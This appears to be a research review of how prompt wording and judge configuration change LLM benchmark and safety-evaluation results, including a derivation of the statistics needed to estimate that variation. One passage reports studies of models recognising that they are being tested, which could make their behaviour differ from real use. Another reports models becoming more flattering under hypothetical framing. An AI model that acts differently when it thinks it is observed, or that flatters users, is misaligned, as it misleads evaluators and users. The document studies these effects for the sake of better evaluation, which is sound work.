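The HarmBench benchmark contains 400 harmful requests, on subjects from chemical weapons to copyright. A judge model labels each reply as harmful or not. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one reply per request from each of six models, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label the same replies repeatedly, changing only the judge's instructions. The 12 versions of the instructions defined harm in the same way but differed in phrasing, in whether the judge assessed each claim separately, and in whether it received an expert persona.

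| Model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

The replies never changed, so all of this variation came from scoring. Most of it came from phrasing. Among versions with the same structure and the same choice about the persona, the largest difference averaged 10.8 points per model, compared with 13.4 points across all 12 versions.

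The rankings mostly held, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.89. But if a developer had set the limit at 20%, DeepSeek V3 would have passed under three of the 12 judge prompts and failed under the other nine. Zhang had no human labels to compare with the verdicts, so the experiment can't show which prompt is right.

The harmful rate moved by 39.6 points for copyright requests, compared with 4.3 for chemical and biological ones. Copyright makes up a quarter of the benchmark, so it can move the overall rate by about ten points, while the other six categories together can move it by less than three. Much of the instability is therefore about whether a paraphrase of a protected text counts as harm, and readers worried about weapons would do better to look at the chemical and biological category separately.

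### Rewording the test itself

Alignment evaluations measure a model's tendencies, such as lying or flattering the user, rather than its abilities. Evaluators can vary the format of these tests, and also their tone or framing, for example by presenting a request as hypothetical. Changes in tone or framing are not clearly meaning-preserving. A model may be right to reply more gently to an anxious user, but it fails if it says something false to please them. Evaluators have to decide in advance which parts of the reply should stay the same.

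There is still little evidence on current models. Exploratory tests in 2026 gave noisy results, and the same kind of rewording raised the rate of bad behaviour in one model and lowered it in another. Larger changes of tone or framing didn't reliably have larger effects than typos or formatting changes. Hypothetical framing was a partial exception, since it tended to make models, mainly the weaker ones, more flattering.

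Noise is hard to avoid when each scenario is expensive to run. Suppose a model lies in 30% of its replies to one scenario. With 20 runs of the original prompt and four of a reworded one, the difference between the two measured rates has a 95% interval of about ±49 percentage points, so only a very large effect would be detectable.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is a form of distribution shift if real requests lack the signs it responds to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether recorded conversations came from tests or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, the probability of rating a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing scores 0.5. Using the same questions for every model lowered the scores by up to 0.08, so this result also depended on wording. The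 study measured whether models can detect tests when asked, not whether they behave differently as a result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

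### Triage advice

Medical tests can compare models with experts who read the same reworded cases. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five models with ten physicians on triage, which means deciding how much care a patient needs. For each case, the models and physicians decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to see a clinician in person, and whether they needed a test or referral. After excluding cases where gender was medically relevant, the team had GPT-4o rewrite the rest by swapping or removing the patient's gender, or by making the description more colourful or more uncertain.

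The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians who read the original version. GPT-4o scored 91.7% on the original cases and the physicians 90.5%. A more colourful description lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. MedGemma, a medical model, had the lowest accuracy on the original cases but never lost more than 3.6 points.

A rewrite can accidentally change the medical facts, so the team repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority recommendation was the same before and after the rewrite. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in points, across the four kinds of rewrite.

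| | Average | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |

(The −0.7 for DeepSeek is probably a misprint for −10.7, which would fit the average.)

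The models' drops in performance are good evidence of prompt sensitivity, although an unchanged yes/no recommendation doesn't prove that two descriptions are medically equivalent. The physicians' steady results in this table aren't evidence that they are robust, because the team selected cases on which the physicians were steady. The comparison on all cases is fairer to the models, and GPT-4o's performance still dropped much more than the physicians' when the tone changed.

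Accuracy also counts a missed emergency and a needless appointment as equal errors. Gourabathina and colleagues found that most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and that rewording often made this worse. A clinic that adopted such a model to save time might get more visits. All five models are older than the current leading ones, so the effects may differ in size for newer models, but the study design would work for any model.

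### Leading questions and repeated questions

Patients' questions often reveal the answer they expect. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs of questions such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Both questions in a pair came with the same summaries of clinical trials. A judge model then recorded whether each reply described the treatment as raising the medical outcome in question, lowering it, leaving it the same or having an uncertain effect on it.

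Replies to the positive and negative framings of a question agreed in 72.0% of cases. In the control, the models received the positive question twice, and their two replies agreed only 76.2% of the time. About 24 of the 28 points of disagreement between opposite framings would therefore be expected without any change of wording. The remaining four points are statistically significant, but they may not come entirely from framing, because the control never repeated the negative question and replies to that question might vary more from run to run.

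The effect grew in longer conversations, where a simulated patient kept pressing the same view. Whether the patient used technical or plain language made no significant difference. The 76.2% may matter more to a patient, because it means that asking again can produce a different conclusion from the same evidence. Some of that disagreement may be the judge's error.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) draws a more dramatic conclusion from weaker evidence. The study tested five older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, on 100 medical exam questions from MedMCQA. Replacing words or rearranging sentences lowered the scores by about 2 to 8 points. These scores measure how closely a reply resembles the reference answer, how often the model gives a valid response and how often it follows instructions, so none of them directly measures medical accuracy.

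As Alkaeed acknowledges, similarity is a poor measure of safety because "start insulin" and "do not start insulin" share most of their words. Some replacements also changed the meaning. For example, "auscultation", which means listening to the body, became "stethoscope", the instrument used to do it. The results fit the view that rewording lowers performance somewhat, but they can't support the abstract's warnings about dangerous doses.

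### Personality questionnaires

Some researchers give models psychological questionnaires written for people. A statement such as "I get upset easily" has no correct answer, so the result can only be a profile. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires on subjects such as personality, moral values and attitudes to social hierarchy. Each model answered all 157 items five times in Chinese and five times in English.

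The team then repeated everything with a second prompt, which began "Please complete the following" instead of "You are now completing". Most of the remaining instructions were identical, but some models' answers shifted noticeably, while those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini changed little. The questionnaire on moral values was the most sensitive to the change, and those on social dominance and sadistic impulses were comparatively stable.

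Wording may not explain all of these shifts. The team used the first prompt in April 2026 and the second in late June, and the companies may have updated their models in between. Running both prompts in the same week would largely have ruled this out. The sensitivity measure also includes chance variation between runs, because it averages absolute differences.

Language had a clear effect on whether models answered. Kimi-K2 left 34% of the items unanswered in English but only 6% in Chinese. These rates also depend on the test software. The prompt allowed a model to reply "N/A", but the software then asked again, up to five times in total, and kept the first valid answer. If a model has an independent 80% chance of declining each time, it leaves 33% of items unanswered under this rule. At 90% it leaves 59%, so a ten-point change in the tendency to decline would appear as a 26-point change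 in the results.

Models still answer the same prompt in characteristic ways. Given the answers and refusals from one run, a classifier trained on the other runs identified the right model about 84% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. But all of those runs used the first prompt, so the result doesn't show that a profile describes a lasting trait.

If answers depend on wording, a questionnaire can support a comparison between two models only when the gap between them is larger than the shifts caused by rewording, and only for the languages tested. It might also show that an update has changed a model's habits, provided the prompt stays fixed. Predicting how a model will act requires separate evidence, because a model that rejects every cruel statement in a questionnaire may have learned only to reject such statements, and could still help with a cruel request.

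### How many trials does a rare failure need?

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, makes this probability equal to 0.05:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Supporting a claim that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials.

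Small tests can miss prompt sensitivity. If one wording produces a failure in 0.1% of trials and another in 2%, the second produces failures 20 times as often, but it still has a 13% chance of producing none in 100 trials. An evaluator might then report that both wordings are safe.

Testing many variants of one scenario doesn't solve this, because the variants share whatever makes the scenario safe or dangerous. Suppose a model fails in 5% of scenarios, and in those it fails under every wording. An evaluator who picks one scenario at random and tries 300 wordings has a 95% chance of seeing no failures. The formula would then give an upper bound of 1%, a fifth of the true rate.

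A rough correction divides the number of trials by

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

where *m* is the number of variants per scenario and *r* is the correlation between the results of two variants of the same scenario. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), for example, describes a design with ten rewordings of each of 200 medical questions. If *r* were 0.5, the 2,000 variants would be worth about 364 independent trials, and a clean result would give a bound of 0.8% instead of 0.15%. But a test without failures provides no way to estimate *r*. The safe choice is to count only the 200 questions, which gives 1.5%.

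The bound also assumes that the judge detects every failure. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. The bound applies only to scenarios like those in the sample. A search for failures is not a random sample, and its result depends partly on how well the search was done. Anthropic acknowledges in its audit work that failure rates may differ between models partly because it had not found the set-up most likely to make a given model fail. Agent tests have even more set-ups to try because the scaffold can also vary.

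## How many prompts are enough, and how should the results be summarised?

A model's score can change by several points under another reasonable prompt, so a dependable figure requires testing more than one. The call to do this routinely goes back to Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo reword the instructions for 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard and ten from LMentry, a set of simple language exercises such as writing a word without a given letter. After checking the rewordings by hand, they kept an average of 175 per task for BIG-Bench Hard and 240 for LMentry. They ran up to 16 open models on these, which produced about 6.5 million answers. Smaller tests added four OpenAI models and 14 tasks with human-written instructions.

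The best model often changed with the wording. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that ToRR also uses, ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMentry tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-Bench Hard. On one BIG-Bench Hard task, T0pp ranked first of 11 models under one wording and ninth under another. On 15 of the 25 tasks, the team found two valid wordings that gave mostly opposite rankings of the models.

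Those last two results are extremes, because the team picked the pair of wordings that agreed least, and a task with 175 wordings has more than 15,000 pairs. Some LMentry tasks have only 26 items, so one changed answer moves the score by almost four points. Kendall's W is better evidence because it covers all the wordings of a task. It suggests that a single wording gave a roughly usable ranking on most of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks but not on LMentry.

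The benchmark's original wording was also atypical, scoring higher than the estimated average across wordings in 72.5% of cases for the OpenAI models. These models are all several generations old, so the size of the effect is only of historical interest, but the argument about how to summarise the results doesn't depend on it.

### Mean, best and worst

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right summary depends on who will use it. They recommend the mean over prompts to developers presenting a new model. The mean also suits a company whose customers type their own requests and can't be expected to tune them, because it estimates how well the model will work for those customers on average.

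A developer who builds a product around one fixed template can search for a good one, so the score under the best prompt is more relevant. That score needs to be checked on new items, as the team advises. Suppose 200 prompts are equally good, but their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 3 points. The highest of the 200 scores will then be about 8 points too high, and the product will do worse on new questions than the developer expects.

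For platforms that offer many different tasks, the team proposes a combined score:

combined score = best × (1 − (best − mean))

On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B scored 74% with its best wording but averaged only 17%. The combined score multiplies the best score by one minus the gap between the best and the mean, which gives 0.74 × 0.43 = 0.32. A hypothetical model with a best score of 50% and a mean of 45% would get 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475 and rank higher, although its best score is 24 points lower.

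None of these summaries is enough for an operator who must avoid failures, such as a clinic or a bank. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) suggests quantiles of the scores across prompts. The median describes typical performance, and the 95% quantile is what an expert prompt writer could achieve. The 5% quantile, which 95% of prompts match or exceed, describes the low end for people without that experience. A stricter operator might want worst-case accuracy.

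| Summary | Most useful to | Effect of trying more prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | a company whose users write their own prompts | settles on a fixed value |
| Best prompt | a developer who can choose the template | can only rise |
| 5% quantile | an operator worried about clumsy prompts | settles, but slowly |
| Worst-case accuracy | an operator for whom any failure is costly | can only fall |

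Output consistency can also only fall as wordings are added, because it counts an item as consistent only if all the answers agree. SCORE, a 2025 framework for testing robustness, avoids this with a consistency rate, which is the share of pairs of answers to the same item that agree. It reports this rate alongside the model's accuracy across different set-ups. Suppose a model answers B under four wordings and C under a fifth. Six of the ten pairs agree, so the item's consistency rate is 60%, while output consistency counts the item as a failure. Adding wordings makes the estimate of the consistency rate more precise without tending to lower it.

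### The worst case depends on how many wordings are tried

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, argue that evaluators should report the worst case because it is the lower bound on the quality users will get. They took everyday requests from the AlpacaEval benchmark, had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each, and revised these by hand. GPT-4 Turbo acted as the judge, estimating how likely each tested model's reply was to beat GPT-4 Turbo's own reply to the same request, so a score of 50% means the two were judged equally good.

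The Llama 2 70B chat model averaged 29.2% over the 11 wordings of each request. It scored 9.4% on the worst wording of each request and 54.9% on the best. The worst wording was chosen separately for each request, so no single style of prompt produced the 9.4%. A user would get that result only by happening to use the worst wording every time.

One objection is that the lowest score from 11 wordings will be lower than the lowest from five for any model. The paper's figures for this model, which are averages over all possible selections of a given number of wordings, support this objection.

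| Wordings tried | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst per request | 29.2% | 21.0% | 15.4% | 11.2% | 9.4% |
| Best per request | 29.2% | 37.3% | 45.2% | 52.2% | 54.9% |

Cao and colleagues say that the scores level off, and they consider ten paraphrases sufficient. The absolute drops do get smaller, but each doubling of the number of wordings still cut the worst-case score by about 27%. If that continued, the score would be about 8% with 16 wordings and 6% with 32. Some of the fall is also due to chance, because the lowest of many noisy verdicts tends to be one that noise pushed down.

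A worst-case score is meaningful only if the number and kind of wordings tested are reported with it. It can be used to compare two models fairly on the same 11 wordings, but it isn't a lower bound on the performance users will see. If the wordings are a random sample, the next one drawn has a 1 in 12 chance of scoring worse than all 11.

The 5% quantile is steadier, but estimating it also takes many prompts. An evaluator has to try 59 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one from the worst 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. With ten prompts, the chance is 40%.

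Cao and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which prompt wordings a model will handle worst, so evaluators have to test the wordings on each model. Only 2% of the worst wordings were the same for all three Llama models in the study, and almost none were the same for all seven models. When asked to choose between its own best and worst wordings, the 70B model picked the best 58.9% of the time, and the other models did little better than guessing.

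Averaging the model's token probabilities over all 11 wordings raised the worst case, since every wording then leads to the same reply. Llama 2 70B scored 31.4% this way, slightly above its mean across the separate wordings. But the 13B version scored 17.3%, well below its mean of 24.0%, so an operator should test averaging before paying several times as much per answer.

### The standard error over prompts and items

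If the aim is to estimate the mean, the number of prompts needed depends on how much prompts differ. As in Brittlebench's grid, let *yᵢⱼ* be the result, 1 or 0, for item *i* under prompt *j*, and write it as

*yᵢⱼ* = *μ* + *aⱼ* + *bᵢ* + *eᵢⱼ*

Here *μ* is the mean over all the prompts and items that the evaluator could have used. The term *aⱼ* is how much prompt *j* raises or lowers scores in general, and *bᵢ* is how much easier or harder item *i* is than average. The remainder, *eᵢⱼ*, includes chance and the interaction between prompt and item, such as when a wording helps on one question and hurts on another.

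Now average over *k* prompts and *n* items. The evaluator's estimate differs from *μ* by the mean of the *a*'s, the mean of the *b*'s and the mean of the *e*'s. The mean of *k* independent draws has a variance *k* times smaller than a single draw, so if the prompts and items are random samples,

Var(score) = *σₐ*²/*k* + *σ_b*²/*n* + *σₑ*²/(*kn*)

The last term is usually small because its denominator is the total number of answers. Leaving it out gives the approximation

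Var(score) ≈ prompt variance/*k* + item variance/*n*

Suppose a model's accuracy is 70% and the standard deviation across prompts is 4 points, so the prompt variance is 16. A single right-or-wrong result has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, or 2,100 in squared percentage points. Suppose also that all of this is item variance, so averaging over 1,000 items reduces it to 2.1. The standard error is then √(16 + 2.1) ≈ 4.3 points with one prompt and √(1.6 + 2.1) ≈ 1.9 points with ten. The table gives the standard error, in points, for other combinations.

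| Prompts | 100 items | 1,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

More items can't replace more prompts. With one prompt, going from 1,000 to 10,000 items lowers the standard error only from 4.3 to 4.0 points. No number of items will bring it below 4.0, because a prompt that happens to suit the model raises the score on old and new items alike. Using ten prompts on the original 1,000 items also takes 10,000 answers, but it lowers the standard error to 1.9 points. More prompts can't replace more items either, and using 50 prompts helps little on a benchmark with 100 items.

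The usual error bar, which Miller's formula gives for a single prompt, includes only the item term. In this example it would be 1.4 points, a third of the true figure. It is correct for someone who will always use that exact prompt, but too narrow otherwise.

#### Dividing a fixed budget

If an evaluator can afford *N* answers and runs every prompt on every item, then *n* = *N*/*k*, and the approximate variance is smallest when

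*k* = *σₐ*√*N* / *σ_b*

In the example, *σₐ* is 4 points and *σ_b* is about 46. With 10,000 answers, the best number of prompts is about nine, each run on 1,100 items. With 1,000 answers, the best number is about three, which gives a standard error of 3.4 points.

An evaluator who wants only the mean can do better by giving each item its own randomly chosen prompt. Mizrahi and colleagues used this design to save money on the OpenAI models, repeating it 20 times. With 1,000 items and a fresh wording for each, the prompt term shrinks to 16/1,000, and the standard error is about 1.5 points from only 1,000 answers. A pool of 100 prompts gives nearly the same precision. But a single pass has only one answer per item, so it can't measure worst-case accuracy or output consistency, and it has too few answers per prompt to identify bad prompts.

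#### What the approximation leaves out

The interaction is not always small compared with the effect of the prompt itself. Sadrieh measures it by comparing two gaps: the gap between the best and worst prompts for the whole dataset, and the average gap between the best and worst results on each item. The interaction fraction is

1 − dataset gap / average item gap

In the opening section's grid of four items and four prompts, the prompts' scores ranged from 50% to 75%, a gap of 25 points. The gaps for individual items were 0, 0, 100 and 100 points, an average of 50. The interaction fraction is therefore 50%, which means that a fixed ranking of the prompts explains only half of the variation that the items show.

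Sadrieh's figure of 54% for the interaction between template and item is the average of this fraction across models of up to eight billion parameters. The fraction was only 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates did badly on nearly all items, and over 70% on two other datasets. Reporting only the scores of the best and worst templates can therefore hide most of the instability in single answers.

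Leaving out the interaction only slightly overstates the standard error of the mean score. In the example, all of the variance of 0.21 was counted as item variance, although some of it is interaction variance, which extra prompts reduce. If 40% of the 0.21 is interaction variance, the standard error with ten prompts is 1.7 points, not 1.9.

Sampling the wrong prompts would be a worse error than sampling too few. More paraphrases from one language model make the estimate more precise, but only for the kind of prompts that model writes.

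### PromptEval: a distribution from a sparse table

Running 100 prompts on a large benchmark costs 100 times as much as running one. PromptEval, the method that Maia Polo and colleagues propose, fills in most of the table of prompts and items by prediction. It works as follows:

1. The evaluator chooses the prompts and items, which form the rows and columns of a table, and decides how many cells to test.
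2. The software repeatedly picks one of the prompts with the fewest answers so far and pairs it with one of the least-used items that this prompt hasn't yet met. This keeps the tested cells evenly spread.
3. The model answers those cells, and the harness marks each answer right or wrong.
4. The software fits a statistical model to the results. In the simplest version, the probability of a right answer is 1/(1 + exp(−(*θ* − *β*))), where *θ* is the quality of the prompt and *β* is the difficulty of the item.
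5. For each prompt, it averages the observed results on tested items and the predicted probabilities on the others.
6. It sorts the prompts by these estimated scores and reads off the median, the 5% quantile or any other.

The formula in step 4 is the Rasch model, which psychologists developed for human exams. Suppose a prompt has a quality of 1 and three items have difficulties of 0, 1 and 2. The predicted probabilities of a correct answer are then 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27. If the language model has answered only the easiest item under this prompt, and got it right, the prompt's estimated score is (1 + 0.50 + 0.27)/3 = 59%. This estimate also depends on results from other prompts, because they are used to estimate the items' difficulties.

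*θ* is hard to estimate when each prompt has few answers, so more elaborate versions predict it from features of the prompt, such as the number of line breaks or a numerical representation of its text. If prompts with colons tend to do well, these versions give higher predictions for the untested cells of other prompts with colons.

The team tested PromptEval on tables where every result was already known. For MMLU, they ran 15 open models under 100 templates. For BIG-Bench Hard and LMentry, they used results published by Mizrahi and colleagues. Even the simplest version of PromptEval estimated the distribution much better than averaging each prompt's few observed results. Estimating the median took only 200 answers, about 1% of the table for a typical task, but extreme quantiles needed more. Overall, the team estimates that accurate results require two to four times as much evaluation as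 testing a single prompt.

This makes PromptEval least precise where a cautious operator most needs precision. The statistical model also has no interaction term between prompts and items, so a better prompt gets a higher predicted probability of a correct answer on every item. Sadrieh's results suggest that this is often false. PromptEval estimates each prompt's average score, in which errors on individual items may cancel out, but its predictions for individual items shouldn't be used to calculate worst-case accuracy.

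Averaged over all 57 MMLU subjects, scores varied relatively little with the prompt template, and Llama 3 70B Instruct consistently came first. Within single subjects, the gap between the best and worst templates averaged around 10 points for most models. One prompt may therefore be enough to identify a clear leader on a large benchmark, but not to compare models on one of its subjects.

PromptEval can also test the instructions given to a judge model. The team wrote 100 prompts for GPT-4o-mini, which judged the replies of four models of similar ability. The ranking of the four models changed under 36% of the prompts. PromptEval estimated the distribution of each model's scores from about 2% of the possible verdicts.

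### Choosing the number of prompts in advance

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many times an evaluator has to resample the prompt to get a meaningful result. It treats the prompts in a test as a random sample from the space of meaning-preserving perturbations. It then uses the method of moments, which estimates quantities that describe a distribution, such as the mean and the variance, from a sample.

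A simple textbook calculation shows the idea. The evaluator runs a pilot with a few random prompts, calculates the standard deviation *s* of their scores, and decides how large an error *m* in the mean is acceptable. For a 95% interval, the number of prompts is then

*k* = (1.96 *s*/*m*)²

If the evaluator wants the mean to within 2 points, *k* is about 16 when *s* is 4 points and about 62 when *s* is 8. These values of *k* account only for the uncertainty from prompts, so the number of items needs a separate calculation.

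The formula also works for comparing two models on the same prompts, with *s* as the standard deviation of the difference between their scores across prompts. If one model leads by an average of 2 points and *s* is 4 points, about 16 prompts are needed before the interval excludes zero. If changing the prompt affects both models' scores in the same way, the difference varies less and fewer prompts are needed.

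The pilot has to be large enough to estimate *s* reliably. With ten prompts, a measured standard deviation of 4 points is compatible with a true value from about 2.8 to 7.3 if the scores are roughly normally distributed. The required number of prompts could therefore range from eight to 50. Recalculating *s* as results come in is safer than fixing *k* after the pilot.

Existing model outputs can help researchers plan how many prompts to use. DOVE, a public dataset that Habba and colleagues released in 2025, contains more than 250 million prompt variations and model outputs. As Sadrieh describes it, DOVE varies several parts of the prompt jointly, including the delimiters, the symbols that label the options, the wording of the instruction and the solved examples. This matters because the effect of changing one part may depend on the others. With four such parts and five choices for each, there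 are 625 possible prompts, but changing one part at a time from a single starting prompt covers only 17 of them. Researchers can draw small samples of prompts from a dataset like this and check how close they come to the full result, without running any model again.

### Choosing the prompt that wins

Developers can also use prompt sensitivity to raise a model's ranking without improving the model. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) measured how much this could affect the rankings of embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can search, sort or compare them. Many of these models accept a short instruction that describes the task. The benchmark software mteb tests them with one prompt per task and lets whoever submits a model choose that prompt.

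The study covered six open models with up to 0.6 billion parameters and 11 datasets. Three language models wrote the prompts, and the researchers checked them and removed near-duplicates, leaving about 40 per dataset. The researchers then recalculated the ranking under different choices of prompt.

When one model got its best prompt for each dataset and the other five got their worst, any of the six could take first place, including the one that normally came last. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen call this an upper bound because developers don't set their competitors' prompts on a public leaderboard. A company that runs all the tests for its own announcement does control them, though it would have to choose bad prompts for its competitors on purpose. In a milder and more realistic case, bge-large rose from fifth place to third when it used its best prompts and the other models kept their defaults.

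The default prompts put some of the BGE models' published scores near the bottom of the range on several datasets, but most of the six models tended to have published scores above the median for their prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen point out that this needn't be deliberate, since a developer may report the prompt that worked best during development. The results come from small embedding models, so the size of the effect may differ for chat models, but the same selection is possible wherever developers choose their own prompts.

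The advantage of reporting the best prompt grows with the number of prompts tried. Suppose two chat models are equally good and their scores vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 4 points. If one model's developer reports the best of ten prompts, while the other model is tested with a single ordinary prompt, the first model's expected lead is about 6 points. With 40 prompts, it is almost 9.

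Statistical tests offer little protection. In their 2025 review of 445 benchmark papers, Bean and colleagues found that only 16% used such tests to compare models. The usual test, like the usual error bar, also treats the prompts as fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty that comes from choosing them. With 1,000 items, if one of these two equal models led the other by 9 points, the test would show a highly significant difference.

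Kostiuk and Enevoldsen recommend that benchmarks use several prompts or report prompt sensitivity alongside the score. To compare mean scores, an evaluator can choose the prompts before seeing any results and run every model on all of them. To compare models on their best prompts, the evaluator should try the same number of prompts for each model and compute the final scores on items that weren't used to choose the best ones. A developer who reports results from a single prompt can at least state how many others they tried.
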